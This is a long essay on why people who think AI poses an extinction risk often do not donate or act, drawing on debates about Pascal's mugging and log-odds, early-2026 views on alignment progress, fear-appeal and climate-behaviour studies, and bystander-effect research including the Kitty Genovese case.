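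He makes an exception for calculations. It is not overconfident to say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, because the number of possible draws fixes the answer. The claim "my share is too small" also rests on a calculation. The one in a billion in the example comes from dividing one sum by another, so the calibration studies give no reason to raise it. The studies apply instead to the judgement that the whole $100 million would achieve nothing.

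They also apply to the other side. A campaigner who is sure that a donation will help is making the same kind of judgement as a sceptic who is sure it won't. So was Yudkowsky when he wrote in 2022 that humanity's chance of survival was about 0 per cent. His partial answer is that he expects to be wrong about many things, but that most surprises in a hard engineering problem are bad. Someone who misunderstands rocketry is much more likely to cause an explosion than to build a better rocket. That's a fair reason to keep an estimate low, but it can't justify an estimate of zero.

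A commenter in the Szabo thread gave perpetual motion as an example of something people can justifiably give zero chance of success in advance, because well-tested general laws of physics forbid it. He knew of nothing comparable for AI safety, where many of the questions were still confused and unexplored. The problem might turn out to be impossibly hard, or it might be solvable with standard mathematics. I think he is right that ignorance doesn't prove that the work is futile, but it isn't a reason to give money either.

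### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Critics also object to the multiplication itself. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes the problem that Karnofsky later raised against giving to the institute. A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You don't believe him, but whatever small probability you assign to his story, he can name enough victims to make paying look worthwhile. Yudkowsky thought it unreasonable to pay, but he wasn't sure which principle justified refusing. He wondered whether he was resisting arguments that "anyone could make", or simply ignoring very small probabilities.

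The formula for the value of a contribution has the same weakness. If the stakes can grow without limit, they can outweigh any doubt about how much one more contribution would help, and the donor's opinion of the plan stops mattering. Someone who distrusts an appeal for that reason is right that the appeal is flawed.

In 2012 the computer scientist Nick Szabo made a more practical version of the complaint, which the LessWrong thread quotes. He warned against "Pascal's scams", meaning movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with huge consequences, and he confirmed in his comments that he had believers in the singularity in mind. In a lottery with known odds, a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion might justify spending nearly $1 million of effort. But outside lotteries, Szabo argued, a low estimate almost always reflects poor evidence. On this argument,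 a donor who hears "one in 1,000" from an enthusiast learns mainly that the odds are unknown.

Defenders of the Singularity Institute objected that it had never relied on tiny probabilities, because it thought disaster quite likely. Yudkowsky has said that he doesn't take on long projects with odds of success as low as one in 2,000, and that at least one effort to prevent extinction ought to have better odds than that. In his view, an appeal becomes a Pascal's mugging when the whole route to safety has only a tiny chance of working. He sees nothing wrong with each extra dollar accounting for a tiny share of any success, as it will in a large effort with decent odds.

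The journalist Dylan Matthews objected to made-up numbers in 2015, when he criticised Nick Bostrom's argument that the future could hold so many people that even a minuscule reduction in extinction risk outweighs saving a billion lives today. Matthews wrote that giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the risk by one part in 10^17 or by one part in 10^66. The gift would be brilliant in the first case and worthless in the second, and he had no faith that anyone could tell which was true.

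The blogger Scott Alexander replied that we can rule out one in 10^66 because it is absurdly low. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite then hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, a presidential election between Trump and Sanders ends in a tie, and he turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander roughly estimated the chance of all this at one in 10^65, which is still ten times higher than a one in 10^66 chance that the donation works. He added that astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid strike, and that it is far higher than such figures, so Matthews would still have to answer the argument about future people in the case of asteroids.

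Alexander's reply refutes the smaller number but does not support the larger one. At one in 10^17, a $1,000 gift would save less than a ten-millionth of a life among people now alive, so a donor who accepted that figure would have to justify the gift entirely by its benefit to people in the distant future.

Thorstad has concentrated his criticism on that part of the case. Very large estimates of the future's value usually depend on the claims that the risk of extinction is high now, will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. If the risk stayed high, humanity would probably die out soon anyway, so surviving this century would gain it much less. Thorstad objects to people who give such claims a "nontrivial" probability without new evidence and then rely on the size of the stakes. Anyone can invent a future with enormous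 stakes, such as his example of one in which everybody has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he would put the probability of that future below one in 10^100. Defenders of a large future can perhaps assume a 1 per cent chance for one claim, but each further assumption lowers the estimate by more orders of magnitude.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that his 1 per cent figure illustrated how expected value works, and that the carol scenario is far less credible than a temporary period of high risk. Their disagreement is mostly about the stakes. A donor who counts only the 8 billion people alive today can ignore what happens over the next million years. She must still believe that the near-term risk is substantial. Thorstad doubts that too, but a sympathetic non-supporter already accepts it.

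### Personal impact and the size of the risk

People sometimes answer the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing out that the risk from AI is large. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows that this answer fails because what matters is the probability that you make a difference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but you should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

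Thornley nevertheless thinks this probability is high enough for AI. He says that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, and can influence them through a chain of other people. This is the weakest part of his post. If each of four people in a chain has a one in 100 chance of passing the message on effectively, it has a one in 100 million chance of getting through, and it must then still change a decision that matters. The true odds could be much better, particularly for someone who can meet a legislator directly, but we can't work them out from the number of links alone.

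One reply to Thornley was that the argument is often about what a government should do. A government can plausibly lower a high risk substantially, so the size of the risk is a much better reason to act for a government than for a single person choosing a career.

People routinely guard against risks of one in a million, as Lewis (2023) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. Greaves and MacAskill give the examples of wearing a helmet to cycle 35 miles and a seat belt to drive 500 miles. Philosophers and mathematicians who would ignore very small chances disagree about the threshold. According to Thorstad, Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000 and Borel one in a million, while Bradley Monton has recently proposed 5 in 10^16.

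The $1,000 gift in the worked example, at a probability of one in a billion, fails Borel's test but passes Monton's. The full $100 million, at one in 10,000, passes every test. So if 100,000 people could each give $1,000 but all followed Borel, none would give, and they would forgo a reduction in risk that they all think worth having. A commenter on Thornley's post argued essentially this, that many actions that each look like a mugging can add up to a large and reliable change. This is a good reason not to apply a cut-off to each gift separately. But a donor deciding alone controls only her own $1,000, and if the others don't give, the probability for her gift is still one in a billion.

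### Help that does harm

Some critics accept that a donation would have some effect but doubt that anyone can know whether it would help or harm. In an early LessWrong discussion, one of them compared the Singularity Institute's supporters to a man who concentrates on "heads" while tossing a coin. His thoughts are physical events, so they must affect the coin very slightly, but he has no reason to think they favour heads. The critic argued that when an effect is too small to estimate, the chance of doing harm cancels the chance of doing good.

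Somebody replied by asking whether a person driving to the grocery store is equally likely to end up anywhere else. The answer was that it depends on whether anyone has ever seen the store or knows the way. Another reader argued that if the institute has a two in a million chance of making things better and a one in a million chance of making them worse, the donor is still ahead by one in a million.

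The subtraction is correct, but the critic was asking where the two numbers come from. People who think about a problem usually have at least a slightly better than even chance of improving it, and in many fields that would be enough. Donors to AI safety have had more reason to worry. The Singularity Institute began by trying to hasten the technology it later warned about, so by its own later standards, an early donor who hoped to speed things up was paying to increase the danger. A commenter in 2026 thought most people in the field still believed some respected safety work was raising the risk, though they disagreed about which work.

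The objection is strongest against people who give to "AI safety" in general. A donor can respond by choosing work whose possible harms she understands, or by paying someone to investigate them. A person who holds back because she can't tell help from harm also has a very different view from someone who thinks no one can affect the outcome.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky published his most pessimistic statement on 1 April 2022. Its title, which announced "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, was a joke, but the argument was serious. He said it was obvious that humanity would not solve alignment. He wrote that people find it hard to keep working when even doubling the chance of survival leaves it at roughly 0 per cent. He proposed that they instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, measured by the log-odds of survival.

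The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of dying. A project that doubles the odds adds one bit, because the scale uses logarithms to base 2. The bit is the same size wherever the project starts, but the gain in probability is not:

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
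| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Moving the chance of survival from 50 to 67 per cent adds about 167 times as much probability as moving it from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, so when the chance is very low, someone can do excellent work and barely raise it. But ten bits of improvement, each doubling the odds, would take the chance from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent. Yudkowsky accepts this in principle but advises people not to count on it.

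A chance of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so it is not on the scale, and no number of bits would raise it. His "0 per cent" must therefore be a rounded figure, and the differences lost in rounding can matter a great deal. Doubling a 0.1 per cent chance of survival would save 8 million lives in expectation among people alive today, ten times what the whole $100 million achieved in the worked example.

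Counting progress in bits makes work feel worthwhile when the chance of survival is very low, but it's a poor guide to how much a person should give up for that work. Yudkowsky seems to agree. He says he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50 per cent, where each bit adds the most probability, and that he has since allowed himself to try a little less hard.

He also rejects responding to despair by picking an unlikely scheme and acting as if it will work because everyone is dead otherwise. He argues that people who reason this way tend to make one convenient assumption after another until they are planning for a world nothing like the real one. Their schemes, he says, usually do harm and use up resources that others could have spent preparing for unexpected luck.

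In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish was willing to assume that maximising the log-odds was the right aim, but he found the slogan demotivating. Karnofsky disputed the starting point, arguing in *Success without dignity* that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and that things could still go many different ways. If so, the world is near the middle rows of the table, where extra effort is worth most. He and Yudkowsky could agree on how many bits a project is worth and still disagree enormously about how many lives it would save.

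### Signs of progress in early 2026

Some researchers had become much more hopeful by the start of 2026. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

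The optimists had several reasons. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and appear to pick up a fair understanding of human values. Companies have released gradually better models, so researchers can correct mistakes as they go, whereas Yudkowsky expected them to get only one critical try. Researchers have also begun using weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, said the basic versions of this had worked better than he expected.

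This evidence counts against the claim that nobody can solve the technical problem, but it comes from systems that people could still more or less oversee. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said his field was still working "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. If they are right, success so far is weak evidence about the hardest part of the problem.

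A lower risk can also weaken the case for contributing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he had concluded that current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He and a person in despair would both say that another contribution achieves little. They are at opposite ends of the log-odds curve, where a given shift in log-odds changes the probability least. Even so, a 5 per cent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths among people now alive, so a contribution that removed a small part of that risk could be worth a great deal.

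Transformer also quotes two people who think the risk depends heavily on what governments do. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and serious investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent, and that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try". His view is the most direct answer here to someone who thinks effort is useless, but it is one expert's judgement about what the world could do if it tried very hard. Nobody has measured how much $1,000, or even $100 million, lowers the risk.

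## How a sense of futility reduces action

People considering giving money to reduce the risk from AI have to rely largely on how useful it feels. Psychologists have studied that feeling in people reading health warnings, charity appeals and messages about climate change. Their results suggest that a sense of futility can discourage people from helping, though less reliably than the best-known theory predicts.

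### Witte's model of fear and efficacy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why a frightening message moves some people to act and others to look away. As *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes the model, people first judge how severe the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If they see little threat, they have no reason to consider the message further. If the threat seems serious enough, they then judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

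When people feel threatened and believe they can do something about the danger, they try to reduce it, which researchers call danger control. If they doubt that they can, they are still afraid, so they try to reduce the fear instead, a response called fear control. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists looking for information and planning to get vaccinated as danger control. It lists avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the threat as fear control. Similarly, a driver who reads about crashes caused by texting but doubts that he can stop may persuade himself that he texts safely.

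Fear control could affect someone who is frightened of AI in two ways. She might stop reading about it but still say, if asked, that the danger is real, which would make her a sympathetic non-supporter. Or she might decide that the danger was exaggerated and look like any other sceptic. A survey of people who accept the risk would miss her in the second case, so if Witte is right, helplessness may reduce support for the cause by more than a count of hopeless sympathisers would suggest.

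The model has no step at which people decide whose job it is to act. It therefore accounts for people who don't act because they see no chance of success, but not for bystanders, who may feel threatened and capable of acting and still leave the work to others.

### What fear-appeal studies found

A fear appeal is a message that describes the harm people will suffer if they don't follow its recommendations. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. The studies compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who didn't, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, fear appeals moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison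 group.

The researchers also tested several theories' predictions about the content of the message. In the table, "efficacy statement" means a statement that the reader can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Without an efficacy statement, a fear appeal backfires | Not supported |
| Without an efficacy statement, a fear appeal works less well | Supported |
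| Very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones | Not supported |
| Very frightening messages work better than moderately frightening ones | Partly supported |
| Messages that stress both severity and personal risk improve attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Supported |

The first two rows matter most for Witte's model. If frightened people who feel helpless respond with avoidance or denial, a fear appeal with no reassurance should often leave them less willing to act than if they had never seen it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which this happened. They did find that reassurance made fear appeals more effective, which the model also predicts.

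This is only an indirect test of how people behave when they believe that nothing can work. A fear appeal always recommends something. A leaflet on breast cancer that never says screening works still tells women to go for screening, and most of them already know why. The analysis also compared messages with and without reassurance, while the question about AI is whether people who have no hope act differently from those who do. It counted a message as reassuring if it addressed either kind of efficacy, so it can't show whether response efficacy, the kind that a futility judgement denies, made the difference. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people felt.

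Other researchers are much more skeptical of fear appeals. A 2013 meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found negative effects in some cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites a later article in which Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases.

Studies of attitudes and intentions also provide little evidence about people who already have the right attitude but do nothing. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports generally favourable results for attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured what people did. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many got the vaccine.

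It can also be hard to change people's minds about whether an action works. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, a message meant to raise readers' sense of efficacy made them more confident that they could take precautions, but had no detectable effect on their belief that the precautions would help. Participants who read a more threatening article averaged 57.99 on intention, compared with 58.12 for those who read a milder one. This is weak evidence against fear appeals, because the more threatening article made people feel only slightly more threatened than the milder one did.

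### Feeling useless while doing some good

People can feel that helping is futile even when they know it would do some good. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) coined the title word for this illusion of ineffectiveness, which they think people feel when they are aware of others they can't help. They got the idea from two older findings. In one, people were less supportive of a plan to save 4,500 refugees by sending clean water when the refugees' camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. In the other, people gave much less to a starving seven-year-old after learning that the child was one of millions who needed food.

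In their first study, they gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and a letter inviting them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some students read about one child, either a girl called Rokia or a boy called Moussa. Others read about both and were told that their money would go to one of them, but not which one. Although the money would help one child either way, the average donation was 26.5 kronor for a single child and 20.2 kronor, about a quarter less, for one of the pair.

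The students who read about the pair also felt less good about donating. They rated the chance of making a real difference at 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.4 in the single-child group, but the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers think the students gave less because sadness about the other child reduced the warm glow of helping, a reward also included in Yudkowsky's 2006 list.

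In later studies they asked people to rate that glow. An online sample of 543 Americans gave an average of 54.9 out of 100 for helping one child. The average fell to 50.8 when the picture included a second child whom they couldn't help, and to 47.1 when it included six. The results were mixed when there were two children to help. Adding one who couldn't be helped raised the average from 55.8 to 60.4 when separate groups rated the two situations, though not significantly, and lowered it from 53.7 to 51.4 when the same people rated both.

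Västfjäll and colleagues then replaced the six unreachable children with other images. Neutral shapes did not reduce the warm glow, but unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark, reduced it about as much as the children had. A shark has no bearing on what a donation to a hungry child achieves, so people seem to have let an unrelated bad feeling affect how they felt about donating.

These studies are good evidence about feelings but much weaker evidence about giving. Only the first study asked for donations. The students had real coins and an envelope, but the researchers describe measuring the amount circled on a form, and they later call the donations hypothetical. The two groups in that study also differed in whether they knew which child they would help. The second study addressed this by naming the child, but it measured only feelings.

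If the effect extends to giving, donors to AI safety should be very prone to it, because any one contribution leaves almost all the danger in place. In the worked example above, $100 million lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If the risk started at 10 per cent, it would still be 9.99 per cent afterwards. A donor might pay more attention to the 9.99 per cent than to the 800,000 lives saved in expectation, and lose the wish to give. She could do so while accepting that the arithmetic is correct, so she would not have made a futility judgement. However, she may never have had much of a warm glow to lose, because unlike a donor to Rokia, she can't picture a particular person her money helps.

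### A gloomy message in 63 countries

The best large test of whether gloom discourages people comes from research on climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) analysed results from 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share a climate fact on social media.

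At the end, participants could do some tedious work to help the climate. They searched pages of 60 numbers for any with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to have one real tree planted for each page a participant finished, up to eight pages. Participants could stop at any time without penalty.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Change from control group |
|---|---|---|
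| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer to home | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read as an adult | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | The gloomy message | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No intervention raised it |

The gloomy message told readers that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who feared only starving polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface". It had the largest effect on sharing of any intervention, but people who read it appear to have planted fewer trees than the control group.

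The message may have made planting a few trees seem pointless. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest this and link it to learned helplessness, the idea that people who have found they can't affect an outcome stop trying even when they could. They also found that the interventions that reduced planting took the longest to complete, which could also explain the reductions, since people will spend only so much time on a survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, and five other interventions appeared to increase planting.

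Two more results make futility a doubtful explanation for the whole pattern. Writing to a future adult about one's own efforts also reduced planting, as did an appeal to join in with other people, though neither implies that the problem is hopeless. Another intervention, meant to give people hope, described successful campaigns, the recovery of the ozone layer and the time still left to make a difference. It did not increase planting, even after the adjustment for time, when five other interventions did. If a sense of futility had been the main obstacle, this message should have helped. However, about half of the control group had already finished all eight pages, so there was limited room for improvement.

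The difference between sharing and planting may also have little to do with hope. Saying one would share a post takes a few seconds. The post called eating less meat and dairy an easy way to fight climate change, so even people who had just read the gloomy message had something encouraging to pass on. Agreeing to share might also have made some people feel they had done their part. In every group, the people who were willing to share planted more trees than the others, which counts slightly against that last explanation, although keen people would probably do more of both anyway.

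### Discouragement among people who worry about AI

In *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how discouragement may spread among people who already accept the danger from AI. He draws on conversations with about 100 people aged 30 or over who were worried about AI before the subject became fashionable. Many had tried to warn mainstream intellectuals and institutions, who ignored them or scoffed. At least 30 people he knew had decided that such institutions could never be trusted, and he thought their attitude was affecting a younger generation.

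He thinks they made the fundamental attribution error, which means attributing someone's behavior to a fixed character when circumstances may be responsible. They treated humanity's first response to the warnings as permanent, but the case for worrying gets easier to make as AI improves. He advises them to politely repeat something that was badly received five or ten years earlier and see whether anyone new takes an interest. He tells younger readers "maybe don't give up" if someone older says there is nothing they can do and they should just give up.

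Critch doesn't say how many older people give this advice, or whether anyone who received it stopped trying. One commenter denied that anybody gives it. He said newcomers propose an idea that runs into a fundamental barrier, then suggest patches that won't get past it, and experienced people tell them to stop generating solutions and study the problem. He also thought older people were more pessimistic about institutions because they had more experience and were right. Critch replied that this might be true for other causes, but AI was changing so fast that past failures to persuade people were a poor guide.

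Critch and the commenter may both be accurately describing the same conversations. A newcomer who hears three times that his idea can't work may well conclude that no idea can work, whatever the speaker meant.

The 100 people are also an odd group for studying inaction, because Critch met them largely through events for people who care about such risks. They despaired of persuading institutions, which left them free to do something else. One commenter had given up hope in the Singularity Institute by 2013, expecting it to fail like everyone else, and then took up, as a hobby, the question of why organisations drift from their aims. Another, who had recently written a pessimistic post, complained that he couldn't find a single person doing activism full time. He had persuaded his father, a religious man of 60 with no technical background, in under an hour, and had no intention of "just rolling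 over and dying". Yudkowsky also kept working after he put humanity's chances at about 0 per cent.

Critch is only one observer, though a well-placed one. His account makes it plausible that discouragement passes from older to younger people in this field, but he had no comparison group and never met the people who gave up early and stopped coming to events.

### Which comes first

Suppose a survey of people who worry about AI found that 50 out of 100 non-donors call the problem hopeless, compared with 10 out of 100 donors. This gap could have several explanations. Hopelessness may have stopped the non-donors from giving. Or they may have kept their money for another reason, such as the distaste that held Dickens back, and later found it comfortable to call the problem hopeless. The donors may have become more hopeful after they gave, because they met people who were making progress. Or some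 of the non-donors may be depressed, which would make them both gloomier about AI and less likely to act. The shark pictures slightly support this last explanation, since they suggest that unpleasant feelings can make helping less rewarding whatever a person believes about the cause.

Real findings can also fit more than one explanation. *The Capacity to Care* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Clayton on climate anxiety, which found that people who felt both threatened and helpless tended to withdraw. Witte's model predicts this, but so do most of the other explanations.

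In Witte's model, a belief can even come after the failure to act. The driver described earlier decides that he can text safely because he is frightened and doesn't think he can stop. Someone frightened by AI might similarly calm herself by deciding that nobody can do anything, so that she no longer has to look for something to do. Her sense of futility would be sincere, and proving it wrong might only make her look for another way to stay calm.

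Hopelessness can also prevent the attempts that would test whether it is justified. In the discussion under Critch's post, the commenter who wanted more activism asked why nobody had seriously tried to win over the general public. Someone answered that no competent person had tried because any competent person could see that they didn't know how. This may have been true, but if every capable person reasons this way, nobody tries, and the lack of any success then looks like proof that it was impossible.

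Experiments can help test whether a sense of futility reduces action, because researchers can change the belief and see whether anything else changes. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues randomly assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 interventions or a control group. They then asked participants how much impact various actions would have and whether they intended to do more of them. Thirteen interventions raised perceived impact, but only six raised intentions. Telling people how much each action reduces emissions made the actions seem more effective but left intentions about the same.

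The intervention that most increased people's intentions to act asked them to imagine living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. It increased their fear and anger, but not how much impact they thought acting would have. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing people's beliefs about impact may be neither necessary nor sufficient to motivate them. Self-efficacy looked somewhat more promising, because the two interventions that raised it most also raised intentions.

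This is a real problem for the claim that people fail to act mainly because they think acting is useless, but it is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the researchers asked how much an action would help if many people did it, not whether one more person would matter. Someone could give "everyone flies less" the highest rating and still think her own flight makes no difference. Second, most participants probably already thought that the actions did at least some good. Convincing them that a moderately useful action is very useful may change little, even if a great deal could change when someone who thought it completely useless learns that it works at all.

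A better test would start with people who already accept that AI is dangerous. Researchers could randomly give them more or less encouraging evidence about the chances of reducing the danger, then offer them an easy way to give real money or write to a legislator. If those who got the encouraging evidence became more hopeful but were no more likely to give or write, hopelessness probably hadn't been stopping them.

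### From climate change to AI

Participants in the climate experiments could eat less meat, drive less or fill in another page of numbers, and each of these has a small but fairly certain effect. A person worried about AI has fewer options. She can give money, contact a politician, join a protest or perhaps change career, and any of these will most likely have no visible effect. Response efficacy should therefore be lower for AI, and a frightening message is less likely to be followed by an obvious next step. On Witte's model, this makes avoidance more likely.

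The tree-planting result is the hardest to apply to AI. If the gloomy message reduced planting by making people feel helpless, it could reduce action on AI risk considerably more, because participants at least knew that finishing a page would get a tree planted. If the message used up people's patience instead, the result has almost nothing to do with AI, since a donation takes a couple of minutes. Vlasceanu and colleagues say future studies should check whether their findings apply to actions that don't depend on time, such as donations.

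Most fear appeals also concern dangers that people can avoid on their own. A smoker who quits lowers his risk of cancer whatever other smokers do. No one can lower their own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe without lowering everybody else's, so a person can feel fully capable of writing to a legislator and still doubt that it will make her any safer. The effect for AI is therefore probably smaller than the average of 0.29 standard deviations. More encouragingly, the same meta-analysis found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended doing something once than when they recommended doing it repeatedly. A single donation or letter is a one-time action, like getting a vaccine.

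The American experiment may be the best guide, because its list of actions included donating, volunteering and contacting representatives, which are among the few things ordinary people can do about AI. Its two leading interventions, imagining a preventable disaster and writing to a child, raised intentions to do these things and to make changes at home. But both interventions rely on participants having a reasonable idea of what the disaster would look like and what would prevent it. Most people can picture a flood caused by climate change and know that burning less fuel would help, but even people who are convinced that AI is dangerous often disagree about what form a disaster would take and how to prevent it.

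## The bystander effect: experiments, causes and limits

Witte's model leaves out bystanders. Psychologists began studying them after a murder in New York, and have mostly looked at emergencies that last a few minutes and happen in front of a handful of strangers. Such emergencies are very different from a danger that builds up over years.

### The murder of Kitty Genovese

Winston Moseley killed Kitty Genovese in the Kew Gardens district of Queens early on 13 March 1964. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that 38 people had watched him stalk and stab her in three attacks over more than half an hour, and that nobody had called the police until she was dead. Commentators blamed moral decay, alienation and life in big cities.

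The social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané suspected that the situation itself had held people back. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they pointed out that each neighbour could see lights and figures in other windows, and so knew that other people were watching but not what they were doing. A neighbour might have felt only partly responsible for helping, or expected only a small share of the blame. She might also have assumed that somebody had already called the police.

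The newspaper's story was badly wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked it against the transcripts of Moseley's trial and the research of Joseph De May, a local historian and lawyer. Five residents of the apartments overlooking the street testified. Three had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none reported seeing the stabbing. One saw them standing close together, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Another shouted at Moseley and frightened him off. Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner of the building, out of these witnesses' sight. Moseley attacked her again in a stairwell, where only one known witness could have seen them. There were two attacks, not three, and she was still alive when the police arrived.

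Some residents also appear to have called the police. A man who was 15 at the time swore in an affidavit that his father had phoned them after the first attack. Charles Skoller, the assistant district attorney, said a neighbour, Sophie Farrar, had called and then rushed to Genovese's side. These accounts date from decades later, so they are not conclusive. Skoller also thought many people had heard the screams, perhaps more than 38, and said the prosecution had kept two witnesses out of court because their "horrible conduct" might distract the jury. Some neighbours probably failed her, but nobody has produced a list of 38 people who watched.

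Manning and colleagues looked at ten popular psychology textbooks and found the story in all of them. In 2016 the *Times* called its own reporting "flawed", according to Lumen Learning's *The Bystander Effect and Altruism*. Latané had responded to an earlier round of criticism by saying that the precise number of witnesses is a minor truth (Macmillan Learning, 2014). This is a fair defence of his experiments, which don't depend on what happened in Kew Gardens, but a weaker defence of the story, because Manning and colleagues also dispute that the witnesses could see a murder taking place and that they did nothing.

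### An apparent seizure over an intercom

Darley and Latané tested their idea on 59 female and 13 male students at New York University. An assistant took each student to a small room with headphones and a microphone, where the student learned that the task was to discuss the personal problems of college life with other students over an intercom. The separate rooms were supposedly there to protect anonymity, and the experimenter said he would not be listening. The students would take turns to speak for about two minutes each, and only the speaker's microphone would be on.

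In fact there were no other students, and all the voices she heard came from a tape. The first was a young man's. He said he was finding it hard to adjust to New York and admitted, with obvious embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. In his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, and choked. His voice cut out 125 seconds into that turn. The student could not talk to the other supposed listeners or find out whether they had done anything. The researchers timed how long she took to leave her room, and stopped the experiment after six minutes.

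They varied the number of other people she believed could hear the seizure. In the main comparison, all the participants were women:

| Other listeners she believed were present | Participants | Reported it before his voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

By the end of the six minutes, every student who thought she was the only listener had reported the seizure, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there were four others. The groups were small (85 per cent is 11 people out of 13, and 31 per cent is four), but differences this large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The result in the middle row is less certain, because students who thought there was one other listener were not significantly slower than those who thought they were alone.

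The students who stayed in their rooms seemed, if anything, more upset than those who had gone for help. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and when the experimenter came in they often asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought most of them were still undecided about helping, caught between the guilt of leaving him to suffer and the fear of overreacting or spoiling the experiment.

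Personality predicted very little about how quickly the students responded. The researchers tested 16 measures of personality and background, including alienation and authoritarianism, and the only significant correlation was that students from larger communities were slower. With 16 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of getting at least one such result by luck is 56 per cent.

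Students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected what they did, but the table suggests that many of them were wrong. None of the LessWrong readers who explained why they did so little about AI said they were leaving it to others. This experiment gives some reason to doubt that they would have known if they were.

Afterwards, 20 of 65 students ticked a box saying they had thought the seizure must be some sort of fake. By then they knew it was fake, which may have affected their memories. Students in all the groups ticked the box about equally often, so suspicion does not explain why some groups helped more than others.

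### Smoke in a waiting room

In the seizure experiment, nobody could see how anyone else reacted. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes another experiment, in which participants sat together filling in questionnaires when smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, the researchers watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke thickened until it filled the room.

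Seventy-five per cent of the people who were alone reported the smoke. When three ordinary participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38 per cent of groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a person alone, at least one would have done so in 98 per cent of groups.

In a third version, the participant sat with two people who worked for the researchers and who glanced at the smoke, then went back to their questionnaires. Only 10 per cent of these participants reported the smoke, according to Macmillan's textbook account. Others stayed even as the room became hazy.

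### Five steps to helping

Latané and Darley went on to describe helping as a series of five steps. A bystander has to:

1. notice that something is happening
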